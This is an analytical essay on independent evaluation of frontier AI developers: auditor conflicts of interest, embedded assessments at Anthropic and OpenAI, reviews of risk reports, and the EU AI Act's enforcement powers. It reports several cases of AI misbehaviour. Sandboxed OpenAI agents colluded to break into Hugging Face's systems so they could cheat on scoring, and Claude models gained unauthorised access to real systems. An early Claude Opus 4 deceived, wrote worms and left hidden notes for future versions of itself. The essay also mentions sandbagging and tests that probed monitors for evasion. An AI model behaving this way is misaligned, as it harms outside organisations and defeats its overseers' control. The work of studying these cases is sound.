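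Article 37 lets the platform choose its auditor, the arrangement that did so much damage in Gujarat. Even so, in several of the first audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024, auditors found that the platform paying them had failed to meet particular obligations. An auditor may find it easier to report that a platform's advertising database lacks a required field than to dispute the platform's judgement about a systemic risk, so these reports are better evidence that paid auditors will report compliance failures than that they will challenge such judgements.

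### How evaluators protect themselves

Some evaluators refuse developers' money. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing fees makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, but it then needs other funding, and much of Transluce's came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman considers this kind of funding a serious problem even if no donor interferes. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that funded the inspectors of oil companies. The comparison is persuasive about public trust, but it is less clear which way the bias would run. A donor with shares in a developer may want a reassuring report, but many of these donors give because they are worried about AI, and those who fear catastrophe may prefer an alarming one.

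Editorial control is harder to keep when the evaluator has seen confidential information. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, which wasn't true of METR's other published reports. METR had received more sensitive information than usual. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers can't tell whether the approval process changed anything. A better contract would let the developer remove specific secrets within a fixed time but give it no say over the conclusions.

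The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to standardise such terms. Its standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. Under the standard, the developer may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The Forum lists work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early examples of the standard's use.

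Bak-Coleman looked for conflicts of interest that the standard would miss. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not jobs they recently left or hope to start. In November 2026, METR assessed Anthropic while one of METR's evaluators was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still accurately answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks is METR's own disclosure section, which went beyond what the question required. A less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

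He also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. For instance, Goodfire is an outside assessor for OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But an investor could gain from a harsh report about its rival. The Code's glossary has the same gap, because it defines independence only as independence from the developer whose model is being tested.

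Another objection is that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. That is true, but it is a lot to expect of a checklist for evaluators, because the developer decides whom to invite next and only a contract or a regulator can take that power away.

METR's conflict policy relies on judgement instead of a list of conflicts. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This test would cover job talks, family ties and competitors' investments. Its weakness is that METR applies it to itself, and people tend to underestimate how bad their own conflicts look to others.

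Publishing the details would let outsiders apply the test too. The integrity section of the reporting template in *Audit Cards* (2025) covers how the developer selected the auditor and the auditor's conflicts of interest, pay and incentives. Disclosing the selection process is particularly useful. If a developer approached four evaluators and chose the only one that agreed to let it veto publication, for example, readers would have reason to give the report less weight.

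### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. An employee may know that the company ran a second biology test with a worse result, or that the version under evaluation isn't the one it plans to release.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

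The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts are not enough to determine who is right. Both sides could be describing the same messages, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. A company has legitimate reasons to enforce such rules, especially if a leak could help criminals or expose customers.

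The effect on evaluators could be harmful on either account. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders as little as possible. The evaluator would then get only the official answers and could not know what it had missed. Rules about fees and ownership do not address this problem. An evaluation contract could help by naming the employees who may speak to the evaluator, listing the topics they may discuss freely, and giving them someone they can consult within a day or so about anything else. An employee who followed those terms would have a good defence, and a company could more easily show that someone had broken them.

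### Whether a paid evaluator can be independent

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, is a strong example for critics of paid evaluation. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, received about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for non-audit work. Tech Policy Press cites this case, along with research finding that such incentives systematically bias financial auditors towards management.

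In finance, companies pay their own auditors, and investors still rely on the results. After the Enron scandal, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but added safeguards in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors of listed companies from selling their clients most kinds of consulting and gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also required the lead partner to rotate off after five years and members of the audit team to wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. Finally, it created a public body to inspect the auditors.

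The reply refutes the claim that a paid evaluator can never be independent, but it doesn't show that paid AI evaluators are independent now, because AI evaluation has few of those protections. The Code doesn't require that independent directors choose the evaluator, and no public body inspects evaluators' work. Financial auditors also work for many clients, so most can afford to lose one, while an AI evaluator may have only three or four possible customers.

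Legal liability is another protection that might not transfer well from financial auditing to AI evaluation. Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, which gives them a reason to resist a client. *Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reports one commenter's view that if AI auditors faced the same liability, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An evaluator worried about lawsuits would rather confirm that a developer ran 100 biology questions than argue that the questions were too easy. Liability could therefore make evaluators more independent but less willing to challenge a developer's conclusions.

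Payment by the developer matters less to an evaluator's independence than the developer's power to choose and replace it. An unpaid evaluator that fears losing access is in a weaker position than a paid one with a guaranteed contract for the developer's next four models. The paid evaluator could criticize the first model without losing the work on the other three. The developer's board, not the team preparing the release, should sign the contract, and the developer should be able to end it early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach.

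The AI Office could encourage evaluators' independence without changing the Code. Developers already have to explain their choice of evaluator in the Model Report. If a developer replaces an evaluator soon after a critical report, the Office can ask both of them why.

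## Evaluators inside the company and outside reviews of risk reports

An evaluator who tests a model from outside learns little about how the developer uses it internally, and usually has no role in judging the developer's written case that the model is safe. METR has tried to examine both. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In a review of a risk report, they read the developer's argument that its models are safe enough and judge whether the evidence supports it.

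### Risks that depend on the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can use a developer's internal systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, usually while working in its offices. Their access should match that of employees who do similar risk assessments. Outside inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear power plants and meat-processing plants.

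Embedding evaluators in the company matters most for risks from a developer's internal use of AI. Developers use models to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models, sometimes long before those models go on sale. Suppose two companies use the same model. One lets it edit files in a sealed test environment, where a person reviews every change. The other lets it start training runs and alter the software that monitors it, and nobody reads the logs until the following week. An evaluator who tests the model through an external interface would get the same results for both companies, although the second takes a much larger risk.

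The developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but they would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate. The copy would also soon be out of date, because the developer keeps retraining its models and giving them new tools and permissions.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

The first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, to test whether harmful behaviour could escape notice. METR (2026) reported several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some have since been fixed, and none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called one of the vulnerabilities "highly non-obvious" to anyone without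 specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This supports the case for embedding evaluators in companies.

The exercise covered only part of the monitoring. METR's published account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether someone reviews it in time. The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version. The public therefore can't check the findings, including the reassuring one, against the full report.

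In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved and why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and some joined even though they recognised it was outside their task.

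OpenAI set the period under investigation. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which were missing roughly a tenth of the agents' activity. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

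METR thinks a thorough outside investigation needs much more than this. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and answers to their questions.

Returning to OpenAI's offices helped the investigators get better evidence. They had planned a single two-day visit, but after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. A remote investigator can also ask for more data, but a company may find it easier to share sensitive records with someone who will read them in its own offices.

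METR lists another embedded assessment, published in October 2026. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they also found new vulnerabilities.

Preparing material for outside reviewers can reveal problems before the reviewers see it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

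### What company heads promised and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which doesn't bind either company.

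On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team the access it had promised. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

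OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo Research and Transluce last only months or weeks, so they are closer to a series of projects than to the permanent presence Amodei described.

### Terms for a credible assessment

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedding. More than 100 people signed it, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The conditions are:

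1. The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they may say where they disagree with each other or with employees.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, can speak directly to the board, and publish their findings and evidence. The developer gets limited time to redact, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
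4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The August investigation at OpenAI fell short of several of these conditions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Candid conversations may be the hardest condition to meet, especially at OpenAI, where the October dismissals may have left staff unsure what they can tell outsiders.

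Charnock and colleagues turn the practical side into seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
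| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When do they come? | At the developer's choice, periodically, after events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
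| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if both fail |

The argument for keeping evaluators inside the company continuously is that their findings go out of date as quickly as the systems do. For example, a three-week test in March provides little evidence about monitoring that the developer rebuilt in June.

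The AI Office is now looking at the same issues. The European Commission has invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on using embedded evaluations to assess systemic risks. Its definition of embedded evaluations requires employee-like access "over an extended period", so six days at OpenAI might not qualify. Questions for discussion include who resolves disputes about scope, how long a developer may delay publication, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. The workshop will collect opinions and won't create a duty.

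Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside leading developers, according to Martino Lena. Such teams would depend less on a developer's goodwill if EU law gave them a right of entry. Lena warns that access isn't enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means and when testing can stop. Someone has to dispute those decisions, and one way to do so is to review the developer's written argument.

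### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes a long argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue unintended goals, was unlikely as of July. The argument has eight claims, which rest mainly on three supports:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company knowing is very unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests.
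- Safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in some situations.

Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

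Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

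An agreement on the conclusion can hide a large disagreement about the future. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, is badly misaligned and gets past the safeguards. With invented figures, a developer and a reviewer might reason as follows:

| Estimate | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable enough | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| It is misaligned, if capable | 10% | 50% |
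| Safeguards fail, if both are true | 10% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.001% | 0.025% |
| Risk once a model is certainly capable | 1% | 25% |

A developer and an outside reviewer might both call today's risk low but disagree about the risk once a model is capable enough, with the developer putting it at 1% and the reviewer at 25%. A reader who knew only that the reviewer had agreed with the developer would not know about this difference.

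In earlier reviews, METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusions while questioning some of its reasoning. In the first, from October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, but thought the model could in theory do significant misaligned reasoning without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning.

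METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published both the original review and an update, and expected Anthropic to change the public report. That suggests reviewers can influence a safety argument, although a better argument doesn't by itself make a model safer.

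### Substance, evidence and the Code

These reviews challenge the substance of a developer's safety claims. METR asked whether the evidence justified Anthropic's conclusion, whereas a compliance auditor would ask whether Anthropic had published its report on time and covered the required topics. But the October reviewers had to rely on the evidence Anthropic presented, so they could find flaws in its reasoning but would have struggled to tell if it had left out contrary evidence.

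Evaluators embedded in a company can check the facts, and METR has combined this approach with outside review of risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator under the Code might disagree with a signatory about a risk tier in the same way.

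The public got less of the evidence in return. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. The Forum's conditions might allow these redactions, since they let developers protect critical intellectual property.

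The Code doesn't require either form of scrutiny. Appendix 3.5 covers model evaluations, which don't include reviewing a safety argument. Embedded evaluators who test a model for loss of control could help a signatory meet the appendix's requirement, but examining how the company monitors its own agents goes beyond it. The AI Office receives the Model Report and can question its safety argument. Signatories may also choose to have outsiders help with internal assurance.

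The Office could still push developers to host external evaluators, because the Code often sets the state of the art as a minimum. If leading developers do so routinely, the Office could argue that an assessment of loss of control without such evaluators falls below that standard. A developer could reasonably reply that a general standard of quality is a weak basis for a duty to let outsiders into its offices. Asking signatories to have an outsider review the draft Model Report would be a more modest step, and nothing in the Code prevents them from doing this voluntarily.

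### Familiarity and deference

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

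METR's report on the OpenAI incident contains more direct evidence of pressure. METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with companies and knew it might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

The published reviews don't look deferential, because METR rejected one of Anthropic's arguments and called another far from adequate. Familiarity is more likely to affect emphasis and wording, which readers can't check without seeing the drafts. Keeping evaluators inside the company continuously would increase this risk, since people who share an office for two years tend to become friends. Rotating evaluators would help, but each time one left, the team would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes embedding useful. Replacing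 a few members at a time seems a sensible compromise.

### Dependence on an invitation

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison leaves out the supervisors' legal authority, which a bank can't withdraw after a critical report. A developer can also choose which evaluators to admit. Martino Lena notes that, only days before Amodei made his commitment, Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

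Gyges goes further and suggests that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The results so far don't support that, because evaluators found vulnerabilities that the companies had missed. But Gyges is right that the developer still has authority over the evaluators. A public commitment makes it embarrassing to expel one if outsiders know the terms and would notice the departure, but only a law could remove the developer's power to do it.

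### Secrets and cost

Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems that have nothing to do with their task. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on the developer's own machines reduces the risk of theft, but evaluators will still remember what they saw. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. But employees will say less if supervision means a company escort is listening.

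Developers also face a legal risk, because a court could order them to hand over an embedded evaluator's notes, just as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Under a voluntary scheme, only the developers that take part face this risk. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept it, since assessments are meant to reveal problems. That is a good argument for compulsory assessments, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to volunteer.

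Computing alone can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free credits during its investigation at OpenAI, although three people spent only six days on site. That is a small sum for a leading developer, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident itself had caused great cost and delay. The evaluators' time is scarcer. If an ordinary evaluation takes six people four weeks, as estimated earlier, the METR team at Anthropic could otherwise carry out about a dozen a year.

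Reviewing a written risk report costs much less than placing evaluators inside the company, because a few specialists can do it without special equipment or office space there. A smaller developer that couldn't host a team could still commission a review, and a critical review would show which parts of the developer's argument most need an outsider to check the evidence.

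## What happens when an outside evaluator disagrees

Influence, the last of the four conditions, is a finding's power to change a decision. It matters because a critical finding protects people only if someone acts on it. The clearest example is a developer cancelling or delaying a release because of an evaluator's report. A finding can also lead the developer to move a model to a higher risk tier, add a safeguard or correct its safety argument. Outsiders have trouble measuring influence because they can see what a developer did but rarely know what it had planned.

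### From the finding to the AI Office

Model F from the earlier biology example scores 60% on the developer's test, and a higher risk tier begins at 65%. Suppose an external evaluator fine-tunes the model and gets 66%.

The developer can't simply ignore this result. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, its decision on whether the risk is acceptable must take the whole risk analysis into account, including outside tests. But Samwald and colleagues leave the decision itself to the developer, which has several possible replies:

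- **Accept the result.** The developer treats the model as having reached the higher tier and strengthens the safeguards before release.
- **Dispute the method.** The developer argues that no realistic attacker could fine-tune the model so well. This is difficult if it sells fine-tuning to customers.
- **Move the tier.** The developer raises the boundary to 70%. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new Framework within five business days of approving it.

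If the developer goes ahead with the release, its Model Report should reveal the disagreement.

| Measure | What the developer must provide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | How it decided to proceed, and whether and how evaluators' input informed the decision | Its reasons for discounting the 66% |
| 7.3 | All relevant test results, with samples, and the access and resources that evaluators had | Both scores, and the fact that the evaluator had two weeks |
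| 7.4 | Any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality | The evaluator's own account of the test |
| 7.7 | The whole Model Report, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, by the time of release | Delivery on launch day |

Measure 7.2 is the weakest of these. It requires the developer to describe how the input informed the decision, but not to answer each of the evaluator's points. A developer could write that it "carefully considered" the finding and claim to have complied.

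Measure 7.3 is harder to evade because it covers "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", not only those from the developer's own staff. The developer would therefore have to report the 66% even if the evaluator's full report stayed confidential. If the record of a particular test run materially affects the understanding of a risk, the developer must supply that record too.

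Developers could use the confidentiality clause in Measure 7.4 as a loophole, since they usually help write the confidentiality terms. But commercial secrecy is a poor reason to keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office, because the Office must protect the confidential information it receives. The clause makes more sense for secrets that belong to others, such as the evaluator's unpublished test questions.

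The timing also favours the developer. A developer that qualifies to send an interim report first must include its reasons for proceeding, but can leave out the test results and the evaluator's report. The Office could therefore read the developer's side on launch day and not receive the evaluator's report until three weeks later.

### What evaluators can do for themselves

The Code does not let an evaluator delay a release. An evaluator's best argument for more time is that the developer must complete the full risk assessment, which includes outside evaluation, before release. But the developer sets the timetable, and the Code requires only that it allow adequate time.

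The Code gives evaluators one narrow route to the AI Office. When a developer submits its Model Report, it may have the evaluators send information about their access and resources directly to the Office instead of describing these itself. An evaluator could use this to report that it had only six days for the evaluation. But the developer decides whether to use this route, and the route doesn't cover the evaluators' findings.

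The Code doesn't forbid evaluators from contacting the Office in other ways, but their contracts might. One of Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture is that a signatory does not retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities what they learned about systemic risks while working for it. The wording is broad enough to include evaluators, but a signatory doesn't have to match every example. The EU's whistleblower directive may also help, but it protects people who report breaches of EU law, and a disagreement about a risk tier may not involve a breach.

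Publication also depends on the contract. For evaluators who receive access after release, the Code bans retaliation for publishing and usually limits publication delays to 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 gives no such protection to evaluators who test the model before release. Measure 7.4 refers to evaluators keeping "control over the publication of their findings", but it governs the contents of the Model Report and doesn't override a contract that gives the developer a veto.

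An evaluator that can't publish its original result could apply for access after release and repeat the test on the public model. If the work took ten business days and the developer then used its full 30 business days, the public would learn of the finding eight weeks after launch. The developer could reject the application, as long as it followed its published selection criteria.

### Findings that changed something and findings that didn't

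The best-known case of an evaluator advising against a release came in May 2025, before the Code existed. Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived more than any leading model Apollo had encountered, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version internally or externally. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future versions of itself.

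Apollo objected to how often the early version deceived, though it did not think the model was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm through its scheming. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes this part of the advice along with Anthropic's reply. Anthropic said its own staff had observed much the same behaviour. It attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to that version's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, a flaw it hadn't yet fixed.

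Anthropic then released a later version of Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which has stricter safeguards than those it applied to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also published Apollo's advice in its safety report. Fortune (2025) contrasted that report with the practices of Google and OpenAI, which had recently drawn criticism for publishing safety reports late or not at all.

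Apollo's advice may have made Anthropic take the flaw more seriously, but Anthropic already knew about it and might have fixed it anyway. A critic quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again to test the final model. The criticism is fair, because Apollo never got to check whether the fix had worked. A developer under the Code would struggle to rely only on an outside test of an early version, because the Code's definition of a model generally includes its most advanced and most widely used versions.

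Other outside findings have had mixed results.

| Finding | What the developer did | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| METR warned in April 2025 that its tests of OpenAI's o3 could miss deliberate underperformance | Released the model | None on the release; METR got more information about GPT-5 |
| Apollo Research warned in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have behaved well because it recognised the tests | Released the model | None on the release |
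| METR found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 | Fixed some of them | Better safeguards |
| METR rejected Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research | METR expected it to revise the public report | Probably a better argument |

The o3 case is mild because METR did not advise against the release. METR described the limits of its own work, and Uuk quotes its caveat that the setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". A developer can easily treat such a caveat as a comment on the evaluator's methods rather than a reason to delay release.

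None of these findings visibly stopped or delayed the release of a finished model. Evaluators seem to have the most influence when they find a specific fault that an engineer can fix in a few days, and the least when they report that nobody can be sure the model is safe. The public record may understate their influence, since a developer that postpones a launch after a private warning has little reason to announce it.

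### The Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission the authority that evaluators lack. According to Martino Lena, its main tools are demanding documents under Article 91, running its own evaluations under Article 92 and requesting corrective measures under Article 93. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that Article 101 adds fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

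The Commission published draft rules for using these powers in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request far more access than most external evaluators get. This can include the model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so a developer can't grant access over a connection too slow to finish the test.

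The Commission may also order a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk supported the draft provision because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

The final version is stricter about the experts whom the Commission appoints. They must declare their interests, which the draft had not required, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. The rules still set no minimum length for evaluations and don't require the Commission to publish the results, although Uuk had asked for changes on both points. Outside evaluators might therefore never learn whether the Commission reached the same conclusion.

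Article 5(3) is most relevant to an evaluator who wants to stop a launch. It allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds, at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act.

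The infringement requirement could rule out many disagreements between evaluators and developers. If model F's developer accepted the 66% but released the model without the safeguards its own Framework required, the Commission would have a good case that the developer had failed to reduce the risk. The case would be much weaker if the two sides disagreed about whether a realistic attacker could fine-tune the model so well.

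The Commission also has to know about the problem in time. Because the Model Report isn't due until launch day, the Office can prevent a release only if someone warns it earlier. It can still act afterwards, but the public will already be using the model. Suppose the evaluator's report arrives three weeks after launch, the developer takes three more weeks to supply documents, and the Office's own evaluation takes four. The model will have been on sale for ten weeks, which is more than a third of the time before its replacement if the developer releases a new flagship every six months.

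Safety concerns can also reach the Commission through the AI Act's scientific panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. An evaluator has no right to trigger an alert but could give panel members supporting facts if its contract allowed it. The panel has shown an interest in such problems, and the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

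The Office's small staff is another constraint. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people there worked on AI safety, well short of the 100 that the Code's drafters wanted for the safety unit. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism within Europe in October 2026 over the pace and resources of enforcement. Forty people could investigate one serious disagreement thoroughly but would struggle with several at once.

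### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access external evaluators got and how developers dealt with safety recommendations from outside. The answers could show the Office whether developers usually act on such recommendations or merely record them.

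The best-known inquiries concern the cybersecurity tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Uuk reports that the AI Office asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

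On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

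Under the Code, by contrast, both companies and the other signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But if the Act doesn't apply to a test, the Commission probably can't fine a company for breaking the voluntary Code during that test.

Embedded evaluators examine a developer's internal use of its models. If the research exemption covers most of that use, a developer could reject their findings with little fear of the regulator. If the Commission's broader reading prevails, their reports could become evidence in an enforcement case, which would increase the evaluators' influence but might also make developers less willing to give them access.

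Neither inquiry will show whether the Commission supports an evaluator whose warning a developer has overruled, because both began with incidents that had already harmed outside organisations. A case based only on a disputed test result would be much harder to bring.

### Whether evaluators should have a veto

Evaluators would have more influence if they could block a release until the developer fixed the problem or persuaded them that it wasn't serious. The developer would then have a strong reason to involve them early, since an objection in the last week could delay the launch. This power would also bring evaluators closer to what bank regulators call effective challenge.

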